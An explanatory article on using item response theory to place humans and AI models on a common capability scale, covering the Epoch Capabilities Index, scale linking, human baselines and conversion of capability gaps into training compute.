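# Placing people and AI models on one capability scale across benchmarks

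## What does it mean to put people and models on one scale?

A capability scale gives each test taker one number, inferred from test scores, with higher numbers going with better results. Educational testers have built such scales for people since the early twentieth century, and researchers now build them for AI models too. Putting people and models on one scale means expressing the capability of both in the same units. We can then say that a model stands above the average graduate student and below the average specialist, even if the model, the students and the specialists never all took the same test.

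Researchers need such a scale because a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models, separates test takers only in the middle of its range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from each end. OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 was much more capable than its predecessor GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The later models o1 and o3 would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, so WinoGrande cannot show which is better.

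Percentages also mislead in the middle of the range. *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models* (Fang, Oberski and Nguyen, 2024) compares a test taker who answers one easy and one hard question correctly with another who answers two hard ones correctly. Both get the same percentage, but the two hard answers are evidence of more proficiency, so a percentage means little without knowing how difficult the questions were.

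### Capability, difficulty and slope

Item response theory (IRT) is the branch of psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, that deals with this problem. It treats capability as latent, meaning that analysts can't observe it directly and must infer it from answers to items, the single questions or tasks of a test. According to Livingston's *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* (2020), its main assumption is that a test taker's chance of answering an item correctly depends on only one characteristic of the test taker. Real tests seldom meet this assumption exactly, but Livingston thinks a history test that mixes questions on government, technology and the arts can still come close enough for the method to work.

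The theory links capability to success through an item response curve, an S-shaped graph of the chance of a correct answer against capability. The simplest formula for the curve goes back to the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch in 1960, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, recount in their review. With C for the test taker's capability and D for the item's difficulty, the one-parameter or Rasch model is

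P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(C − D)))

When C equals D, the chance of success is one half. Raising D slides the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. The two-parameter model, which Allan Birnbaum introduced in 1968, adds a slope α for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A large α makes the curve steep, so that the item separates test takers sharply, but only those whose capability lies near D. A small α spreads a weaker separation over a wider range. The steepness at the midpoint is α/4. The three-parameter model adds a guess rate g, the chance that somebody with no relevant capability picks the right answer:

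P = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

With four answer options g is about 0.25, and the chance of success at C = D becomes 0.625, halfway between the floor of 0.25 and the ceiling of 1. (Psychometricians usually write θ, b, a and c for what are here C, D, α and g.)

Logits make the two-parameter model easier to read. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). It is 0 at 50%, about 1 at 73%, about 3 at 95%, and it has no upper or lower limit. In logits the S-curve becomes a straight line:

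logit(P) = α(C − D)

AI models can take the place of the human examinees. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to 183 language models and more than 78,000 questions from 22 datasets, then tested it on answers they had held back. Given one correct and one incorrect answer at random, the fitted Rasch model gave the correct one the higher chance of success about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) did similar work in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, with 192 models and over 5,000 questions from safety benchmarks. Ho and colleagues apply the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of individual items, with the benchmark score in place of P. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a published ranking of AI models, is based on this version.

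### A worked example

Suppose a person with C = 0 and a model with C = 2 attempt three items that can't be answered correctly by guessing: an easy one and two harder ones, one with a shallow curve and one with a steep curve.

| Item | D | α | Person (C = 0) | Model (C = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Shallow | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Steep | 1.5 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

For the model on the steep item, α(C − D) is 3 × (2 − 1.5) = 1.5, and 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)) is 0.82. The other entries are calculated the same way. The model would lead by 22 percentage points on a test made only of items like the easy one, and by 81 on a test made only of items like the steep one. The test takers are 2 units apart in both cases, so the gap in percentages depends as much on the choice of items as on the test takers.

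In practice, the analyst has the answers and must estimate the capabilities from them. Suppose a test taker answers the easy item and the shallow item correctly but misses the steep one. The theory also assumes that answers are independent once C is given, so the probability of this pattern is the product of the probabilities of the three answers. This product is 0.19 for C = 0, 0.36 for C = 1 and 0.13 for C = 2. It is highest near C = 1.04, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate. A full analysis uses the same principle to estimate every C, D and α together.

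The method can't give a finite estimate of C for someone who answers every question correctly, because raising C always makes a perfect score more probable. Livingston's solution is to use a harder test. The same problem affects a group of human experts who score close to 100%.

### The zero, the unit and the anchor

The answers do not determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 100 to every C and every D leaves each difference C − D unchanged, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. Multiplying every C and D by 10 and dividing every α by 10 also leaves the product α(C − D) unchanged. After both operations, the model in the example has C = 120, the steep item has D = 115 and α = 0.3, and the chance of success is still 1/(1 + exp(−0.3 × 5)) = 0.82.

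An analyst therefore has to choose two values, which together are called the anchor. Ho and colleagues anchor their scale to a benchmark by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1, and every other number in their fit is relative to those values. In human testing, analysts usually anchor the scale to a population. Chen and colleagues describe the convention of giving capability a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 among the test takers, which makes the unit one standard deviation of capability in that group.

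The population convention makes it hard to compare groups fitted separately. If an analyst fits one scale to novices and another to experts, and sets the mean of each to 0, the average novice and the average expert are both at 0. In *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*, van der Linden and Barrett (2015) make the general point that the same convention has a different effect in each separate fit. Numbers from the two fits are comparable only after someone has worked out the function that maps one set onto the other.

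### Linking two scales

For the logistic models above, that function is a straight line. With asterisks for the target scale,

C* = uC + v  D* = uD + v  α* = α/u

The guess rate needs no conversion. Finding u and v requires something that appears in both fits, either shared items or shared test takers. A common method uses shared items. It sets u to the standard deviation of their difficulties on the target scale divided by the standard deviation on the original scale, then chooses v so that the mean difficulties agree.

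Suppose two questions have difficulties 0 and 2 in a fit to people, and 3 and 7 in a fit to AI models. The spread is twice as large in the model fit, so u = 2. The means are 1 and 5, so v = 5 − 2 × 1 = 3. A person with C = 1 on the human scale then has C = 5 on the model scale, and a slope of 1 becomes 0.5.

Real constants can be much closer to u = 1 and v = 0 when the two tests are nearly the same. *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing* reports values of u from about 0.89 to 1.08 and of v from about −0.20 to 0.09 for people who sat two forms of one examination. There is no reason to expect a scale fitted to people and a scale fitted to language models to match this closely.

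The connection may also be indirect. In Livingston's illustration, one group of people takes items 1–10 and 11–20, and another takes items 1–10 and 21–30. Nobody takes both 11–20 and 21–30, but the two blocks are connected through items 1–10. If an analyst fits all the answers together, these overlaps place every item on one scale without a separate conversion. In the same way, two AI models that never took the same benchmark can receive comparable numbers if a chain of shared benchmarks and models connects them.

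People and AI models can be linked only through items that both have answered, because no test taker belongs to both groups. The link assumes that those items relate to capability in the same way in both groups (measurement invariance, covered in its own section below). If a question is hard for people because it demands a long calculation, but hard for a language model because of an odd layout, its difficulty differs between the groups and the assumption fails, though the formula would still return a u and a v.

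### Human baselines and the human range

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on a benchmark. Fang and colleagues complain that many published baselines come from convenience samples about which readers learn little, such as the crowd workers behind the human score on MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions. Readers can't safely generalize such a score to humans as a whole. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's.

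If a benchmark already has a difficulty and a slope, a baseline turns into a position by running the curve backwards:

C = D + logit(score)/α

Much human data can be placed on a common scale only by using item difficulties estimated on other test takers, who on AI benchmarks are usually AI models. Livingston thinks most specialists would want at least 150 responses to each item to fit a one-parameter model, and at least 250 for a two-parameter model. A group of a dozen chemists is too small to provide that many.

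Near the top of a benchmark, a small change in score makes a large difference to the estimated capability C. With D = 1.5 and α = 3, an expert group that scores 95% has a C of 2.48, and one that scores 99% has a C of 3.03. That difference of 0.55 units is about ten times the difference between scores of 50% and 54%. Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark can hold scores below 100% whatever the test taker's capability, so a handful of wrong answer keys could lower the experts' estimated capability by half a unit.

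The human range is the distance on the scale between two stated groups, such as novices and experts. It matters because it affects how long AI takes to go from beginner to specialist level. If experts are W units above novices and the best models gain r units a year, AI takes W/r years to cross the range. For example, crossing a range of 1 unit at 0.5 units a year would take two years. The choice of unit doesn't affect the result, since stretching the scale multiplies W and r by the same factor. A narrow range would leave little time between the first useful systems in a field and systems better than its specialists.

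### What a distance on the scale means

W/r treats a unit near the novices as equal to a unit near the experts. People have long disputed whether this is legitimate. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, whose 1905 intelligence test was among the first such scales, conceded that their scale did not strictly measure intelligence the way one measures length. Moses (2025) relates in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* that they called it a classification that served as a measure for practical purposes.

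The logistic models do not escape the difficulty. Replace every C by K = exp(C) and every D by L = exp(D), and the two-parameter formula becomes

P = K^α / (K^α + L^α)

Every probability is the same as before, so the fit is equally good, but the distances between groups change. If novices are at C = 0, graduates at 2 and experts at 3, the step from novice to graduate is twice the step from graduate to expert. On the K scale, the same groups are at 1, 7.4 and 20.1, and the step from graduate to expert is about twice the step from novice to graduate. Wallmark and Wiberg (2025) state in *The Bit Scale* that any transformation that keeps the order of the test takers gives an equally valid version of the model.

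An argument for C over K is that, in the Rasch model, one more unit of C multiplies the odds of success by about 2.72 on every item and from any starting point. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, explains when this regularity is more than a convention. An item that is harder for one test taker must be harder for all, and steps in capability must trade off consistently against steps in difficulty. If answers have this structure, and we require capability and difficulty to combine by addition, then we can only shift or stretch the scale, and distances on it are meaningful.

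Moses considers the claim harder to defend when items differ in slope, because their curves can cross. The shallow and steep items in the table cross at C = 1.75. The steep item is much harder than the shallow one for the person (probability of success 0.01 against 0.27) but easier for the model (0.82 against 0.73). Composite indices of AI capability generally need a separate slope for each benchmark, so the claim is harder to defend for them. Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, observes that the conditions are testable in principle but difficult to verify when answers contain measurement error.

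Some psychometricians conclude that the question has no answer. Wendy Yen, whom Ballou quotes, wrote in 1986 that users should pick a scale by its usefulness for the task, since "choosing the right scale is not an option". Wallmark and Wiberg instead propose measuring distance in bits, by adding up how much the uncertainty about each answer changes as capability rises. A right-or-wrong question that can't be answered by guessing contributes 2 bits in total. This fixes a unit, but the distance then depends on which questions are on the test, so adding more questions of expert difficulty makes the expert end of the scale longer.

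The kind of scale needed to measure the width of the human range depends on the claim being made. If models matched novices on one date and experts on a later one, the time between those dates depends only on the order of scores, so no rescaling can change it. Forecasting when models that have passed novices will match experts requires a scale on which progress is steady. Claiming that the human range is wider in chemistry than in law requires equal intervals and a unit that means the same thing in both fields.

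## How does a composite index place models and benchmarks on one axis?

A composite index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Ho and colleagues estimate the difficulty of every benchmark together with the capability of every model, because developers test their models on different benchmarks and a plain average would favor models that skipped the hard ones. Epoch AI, a research group that employs three of the five authors, uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results appear. Google DeepMind funded the original work and employs the other two authors.

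### The formula and the data

The formula is the two-parameter model with a benchmark in place of an item:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ(x) means 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Each model has its own C, and each benchmark has its own D and α. Ho and colleagues justify the S-curve by supposing that scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability when the benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard, and flatten out smoothly towards 0% and 100% on either side. The more a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, the shallower the slope.

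The formula does not use release dates, developers or training compute, so any steady rise in capability over time comes from the scores.

The data come from Epoch AI's collection of results and consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four fifths of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark have no score. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself, using the same set-up for each model, and took the other scores from outside sources, whose set-ups vary. Where a model had several results on one benchmark under different settings, the data include only the highest.

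They also dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such a model does little to connect the benchmarks to one another. They left out systems built around a single test, because these would have looked more capable in general than they are. Examples include the many programs that wrap a language model to help it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs.

### Fitting 253 numbers at once

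There are 255 unknowns, consisting of 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. Fixing WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1 leaves 253. The fit, which takes a few seconds, starts with every C and D at 0 and every α at 1, predicts all the scores, and then adjusts the unknowns to reduce the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed scores.

The sum also includes a small penalty for large values, a technique known as regularisation. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* writes out an objective of this kind, for M models and B benchmarks:

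Σ(predicted − observed)² + [0.1/(M + 2B − 2)] × (Σα² + ΣD² + ΣC²)

With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, M + 2B − 2 is 253. The penalty hardly affects a model with many informative scores, but it matters for a model with full marks on every benchmark. Such a model would otherwise have no finite estimate, as explained in the previous section. The penalty keeps the estimate finite by stopping it where a further rise would increase the penalty more than it improved the fit, so the estimate partly reflects the penalty's strength.

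Ho and colleagues draw error bars by shifting one capability or difficulty estimate away from its best-fit value until the total loss rises by 5%. A long bar means the data only loosely constrain that estimate. The 5% threshold is a convention, so unlike confidence intervals, the bars have no stated probability of containing the true value.

### Capabilities and the yearly trend

On this scale, GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. Because WinoGrande defines the unit, these capabilities correspond to expected WinoGrande scores of σ(1.60) = 83% and σ(2.65) = 93%. One suggested way to interpret differences on the scale is to compare them with the gap between two well-known models. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is above GPT-4 by about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

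A straight line fitted through the models that set a new capability record when they came out rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year of progress is about as large as the step from GPT-4.5 (2.09) to GPT-5. The ten best models in the data were within about 0.2 units of each other, or a little over four months of progress at that rate.

Extending the line gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, a forecast that Ho and colleagues call naive. They tested the approach by fitting a line to the records up to September 2024. It slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

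A line with one bend, fitted to the history, has a slope of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after it. This is an acceleration of 1.95 times, just below the threshold of 2 for counting an acceleration as detected. In simulations, the procedure falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of histories with steady progress. When the simulated pace did double, the procedure usually detected the change within two or three months.

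### How much the results depend on the choices

Many of these numbers depend on choices that others might have made differently. Replacing the anchor, first with other benchmarks and then with a pair of models, changed the estimates very little. This is some evidence that the computation is sound, but it is weak evidence about the data, because a new anchor mainly relabels the axis.

Dropping benchmarks is a more demanding check. In 100 fits that each left out a random part of the collection, the median trend was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the trends were between 0.43 and 0.64, so the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But this check can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share, and the authors think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

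They also looked for signs that developers train their models to do well on particular tests. They compared recent benchmarks that had scores published by large developers with recent ones that did not. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the published set, which is less than three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size (the p-values averaged 0.22), so the comparison gives no clear evidence of such training.

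A final check replaced the S-curve with a clipped line, which rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. The clipped line fitted about as well, with an R² (the share of variation in scores that a fit accounts for) of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the S-curve. The typical error is about 10 percentage points for both. Some of the larger errors come from models that specialise, for example in code, because a single number can't represent specialisation. The section on whether there is only one axis discusses this.

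### What benchmark averages leave out

Ho and colleagues fit benchmark averages instead of answers to single questions because many sources publish only averages. This let them include more benchmarks over a wider range of difficulty. The drawback is that MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, enters the fit as one number and gets no more weight than a much shorter test.

The way questions are grouped into benchmarks can also affect the result. Suppose a model scores 73% on benchmark A and 50% on benchmark B, and both have D = 1 and α = 1. Ignoring the penalty, the best-fitting curve passes through the mean of the two scores, 61.5%, which gives C = 1.47. If we split A into two halves of equal difficulty and the model scores 73% on each, the mean of the three scores is 65.3%, and C rises to 1.63. The questions and answers are the same, but A now counts twice. A fit to individual questions would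 not have this problem.

If every model scores close to zero on a new, very hard benchmark, all the data lie on the flat part of the S-curve, and many combinations of difficulty D and slope α fit about equally well. Suppose a model with C = 2.5 scores 2%. Then α(2.5 − D) must equal the logit of 0.02, which is −3.9. With a slope of 1 the difficulty is 6.4, but with a slope of 3 it is only 3.8. The error bars for such benchmarks are wide, and the authors believe that their fit probably overestimates the difficulty.

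This matters for placing people on the axis. If a group of experts scored 90% on the same benchmark, their capability would be 8.6 with the first pair of values and 4.5 with the second. At 0.55 units a year, that gap is more than seven years of AI progress. The estimate only becomes useful once some models reach the steep part of the curve.

### From capability units to ECI points

The live index uses more convenient numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that two models fix the scale: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150. On the original scale these models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65. A difference of 0.84 units therefore equals 20 points, and the conversion is approximately

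ECI = 130 + 23.8 × (C − 1.81)

The trend of 0.55 units a year converts to about 13 points a year. The table below applies the conversion to six models and compares the results with the index as of 1 September 2026, after months of additional data.

| Model | Original C | Converted to points | ECI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
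| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 138.3 | 136.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 140.7 | 143.0 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |

The positions are fairly stable. The largest change is 2.3 points, for Claude Opus 4. Part of it may come from test settings, because the original value is for a version with a limited thinking budget, while the index uses the best score at any setting.

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Before fitting the scores, Epoch AI adjusts multiple-choice results so that random guessing scores zero, which turns 62.5% on a test with four options into 50%. It also corrects for known errors in a benchmark. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three lower tiers, so the highest attainable score was 57%, and a raw score of 40% becomes 70%.

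The same gap in capability can produce very different score gaps on two benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

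### The change to a Bayesian model

In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI changed how the index is fitted (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), but kept the S-curve. The old method estimated a single best value for each unknown. The new method is Bayesian: it starts with a broad range of possible values and uses the scores to calculate how probable each one is. A model's published ECI is the mean of its probability distribution, and the 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

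The new version also treats errors differently. Least squares gives a miss of 5 percentage points the same importance anywhere on the curve. Epoch AI now assumes that scores scatter around the expected score μ with a standard deviation of

2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

where σ_b is the amount of noise in benchmark b when the expected score is 50%. If σ_b is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. A miss of 5 points is therefore unremarkable in the middle of the curve but surprising near the top. The fit estimates σ_b for each benchmark separately, so an erratic benchmark has less influence than a consistent one.

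For models stronger than GPT-4, scores changed by only about 1 point on average. The main gain is in comparing models. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities assume that the S-curve and the choice of benchmarks are right. The scale fixes the two anchor models at 130 and 150, so they have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

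### The problem with perfect scores

The new treatment of errors uses the beta distribution, which covers only values strictly between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI clips scores of 100% to 99.9% and scores of 0% to 0.1%. Less than two weeks after Epoch AI adopted this treatment, Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on how the clipping is done.

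The closer the clipped value is to 100%, the more it raises the estimated capability, because the logarithm of the beta density contains a multiple of ln(1 − score). The value of ln(1 − score) is −4.6 for a score of 99% and −6.9 for 99.9%, and it falls without limit as the score approaches 100%.

If a model has a perfect score on one benchmark, with σ_b = 0.1 and no other evidence, its place on the scale depends on how the score is clipped. If we enter the score as 99%, the expected score that best explains it is 97.4%; if we enter it as 99.9%, the best expected score is 98.8%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the model would be 17 points above the benchmark's difficulty in the first case and 21 in the second, a difference due entirely to the clipping rule. In the real index, the model's other scores would reduce this effect.

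Epoch AI limits the problem by including only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. But once a model qualifies, the fit also uses its perfect scores. The leading models have the most perfect scores, and a group of human specialists might also have many.

### Where the index stands

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 on the index, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the top two on the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. A model can therefore rank highest on the index and still fall short of a competent person in an ordinary job.

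Published scores can change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, three points below the later figure. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that every new result goes into a joint fit of all the data, so a model's score can shift even if nobody has tested that model again. ECI scores are therefore best compared within the same edition of the index.

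Using data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record had risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year with earlier, non-reasoning models. Extending the faster trend gives about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge of that interval. One model is weak evidence of a further acceleration, especially because the method changed between the forecast and the score.

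Positions at the lower end are much less certain. In the same data, GPT-5.2 has a 90% interval about 3 points wide. LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023, scores 96, with an interval from 86 to 103. A group of people who scored like the early models would be hard to place precisely, no matter how carefully they were tested.

### Does the axis have a unit?

The comparison between 14 and 6 points a year assumes that a point is worth the same at 125 as at 160. Critics of such indices accept that a higher score generally means a better model, but they object that the axis has no natural unit and that the size of a gap has meaning only under the formula's assumptions.

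Their main argument concerns the S-curve. Somebody has to choose how to convert percentages into distances, because the data don't determine how. On one benchmark, the clipped line makes the step from 50% to 60% as long as the step from 85% to 95%, while the S-curve makes the second step three times as long as the first. The two curves fitted the scores about equally well in the check by Ho and colleagues. Using many benchmarks reduces the disagreement between the curves, because a model near the top of one benchmark is often in the middle of another, but it doesn't remove it.

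Benchmarks and models also develop together, since people write new benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If the newer tests spread similar models further apart, a steady rise in capability could look like an acceleration. The formula should cancel this effect by giving a steep slope to benchmarks that separate models sharply. This works only if all benchmarks follow the same S-curve and enough models have taken both the old and new tests.

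Epoch AI agrees that a single ECI value means nothing by itself and that the zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. But it maintains that the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that other things we care about need not be linear in ECI points, but that a change in the slope of the trend still shows faster or slower progress. Epoch AI also offers a chart that converts any ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark, which gives the value a concrete meaning that doesn't depend on the unit. The section on task difficulty covers another conversion, into the length of the tasks a model can complete.

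The claim of linearity is correct in the narrow sense described in the previous section. On any one benchmark, a ten-point rise multiplies the odds by the same factor anywhere on the scale (about eight on ARC-AGI). Benchmark scores can't show whether two such rises are equally impressive. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, where rises from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal by construction but may not be equally impressive.

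Still, the objection casts more doubt on some statements about gaps than on others. The trend sped up at about 137 points. To make the acceleration disappear, a critic would have to argue that a point above 137 is worth less than half as much as a point below it (6/14 is 0.43). That could be true, but it is a specific claim about how, for example, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 compares with the gap between o3 and GPT-5.5, and people who have used these models can debate it.

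By the same reasoning, it is safer to convert the width of the human range into years using the rate at which models crossed that part of the axis. If the two groups of people stood at 110 and 130, dividing the gap by the current rate of 14 points a year would mislead, because models advanced at a different pace there and a point may not mean the same thing.

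## How is a position on the axis converted into training compute?

The capability axis has no natural unit, but distances along it can be expressed in training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate for language models is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. Meta's Llama 2 7B has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Because the range is so wide, researchers count in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. The gap between two positions on the axis is then the number of OOMs of extra training compute a model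 would need to move from the lower position to the higher one.

A compute scaling law is a formula that predicts performance from training compute. To fit one, a developer usually trains the same design at several sizes. This is expensive, and the result holds only for that training recipe. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided this expense by fitting what they call an observational scaling law to about 100 models that others had already trained and released.

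### Three equations

Write F for training compute, and S for a short list of numbers (a vector) that describes a model's capabilities. The method of Ruan and colleagues then consists of three approximate relations:

Benchmark scores: Bᵢ ≈ γᵢ · S

Compute: S ≈ θ_f ln F + ν_f

New task: logit(score) ≈ β · S + a

The dot means we multiply each number in S by its own weight and add the results. The benchmark equation treats a model's score on each ordinary benchmark i as a weighted sum of the model's capabilities. In the compute equation, each capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The line's slope θ_f and height ν_f are specific to each family f, a set of models that one developer trained at different sizes with much the same recipe. The new-task equation predicts the score on a more complex task, using the same kind of S-curve as in the previous sections.

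The family appears only in the compute equation. Two models with the same S should therefore do equally well on a new task, even if one took a hundred times more compute to train. Within a single family, substituting the compute equation into the new-task equation gives an ordinary compute scaling law.

### Finding the capabilities with principal component analysis

Ruan and colleagues obtain S by principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize many correlated measurements with a few. They used eight benchmarks and 77 base models (models without later training to follow instructions) from 21 families. The analysis treats each model as a point whose eight coordinates are its benchmark scores. It finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, meaning the direction with the most variance, and a model's position along that direction is its first component. It then finds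 the direction at right angles to the first that has the most remaining variance, and so on. The first component would account for all of the variance if the eight scores rose and fell together perfectly, and for an eighth of it if they were unrelated and equally variable.

The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first, which is roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, as general capability. The second gives most weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly to programming.

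This calculation needs an almost complete table of scores. Fewer than 1% of the entries were missing here, while about four fifths were missing from the data that Ho and colleagues used for their index. The calculation also uses raw percentages, so a benchmark can no longer separate the strong models once they all score near the maximum. Combining eight benchmarks reduces this problem, and the first component still distinguished models over at least five orders of magnitude of compute.

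### Straight lines within families

The first component had a linear relationship with the logarithm of training compute within each model family that used a consistent training recipe, with an R² above 0.9. This held even for unusual families such as StarCoder, which was trained on program code.

An R² of 0.9 is weak evidence for a straight line here, because there were fewer than four models per family on average. Llama 2 comes in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the middle model is only 27% of the way from the smallest to the largest in log compute. If its capability were halfway between the other two, the relationship would bend markedly, yet a straight line fitted to the three points would still have an R² of 0.93. The fits show that capability rises steadily with compute within a family, but the relationship could still be curved.

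Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses results from a public leaderboard to argue that the first component is mostly a stand-in for model size. If so, its close linear relationship with compute is unsurprising, because compute is calculated from size. Kearns's own statistical model, which lets size influence several capabilities and allows for measurement error in the scores, predicted results on unseen tasks more accurately. The objection affects how to interpret the component more than how to convert it into compute, since a measure that closely follows size is easy to convert.

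### One position, many amounts of compute

Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. A position on the axis therefore has no single compute value until someone picks a reference family. Ruan and colleagues pick Llama 2 and ask how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model. If P is the model's position, and the reference family follows P = w ln F + b, the answer is

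ln F(equivalent) = (P − b)/w

This works even for a model such as GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. The result is in "Llama 2 FLOP" and may be far from the compute the developer used. Microsoft's Phi models look very efficient on this measure. Ruan and colleagues suspect this is partly because the figures for Phi leave out the compute that other models used to write its training data.

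They tested the method by fitting it to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicting the results of 30 larger ones. On tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size, S predicted performance much more accurately than FLOP did. They also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, again with good results. Compute is therefore useful for expressing a gap in units from outside the scale, but position on the axis predicts performance better.

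### The conversion formula

Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to their single capability number:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), and b collects everything else that makes a model better, such as its algorithms and data. For two models with the same b, subtracting one equation from the other gives

C₂ − C₁ = k ln(F₂/F₁)

Dividing by k gives the natural logarithm of the compute ratio, and dividing again by ln 10 turns it into factors of ten:

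OOM = ΔC / (k ln 10)

Ho and colleagues estimated k separately in three of Meta's model families, each with four models, and averaged the results to get 0.168. At that value, one capability unit corresponds to 1/(0.168 × 2.303) = 2.6 OOM, or about 385 times more compute. They also fitted one line through all the models with known compute, regardless of family, and got k = 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.24. The table shows how much the choice of k matters. The ECI points column uses the approximate conversion from the previous section (23.8 points per unit).

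| Basis for k | k | OOM per unit | ECI points per OOM | GPT-4 to GPT-5 (1.05 units), in OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Average of three families | 0.168 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 2.4 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 2.2 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| All models pooled | 0.22 | 2.0 | 12.1 | 2.1 |

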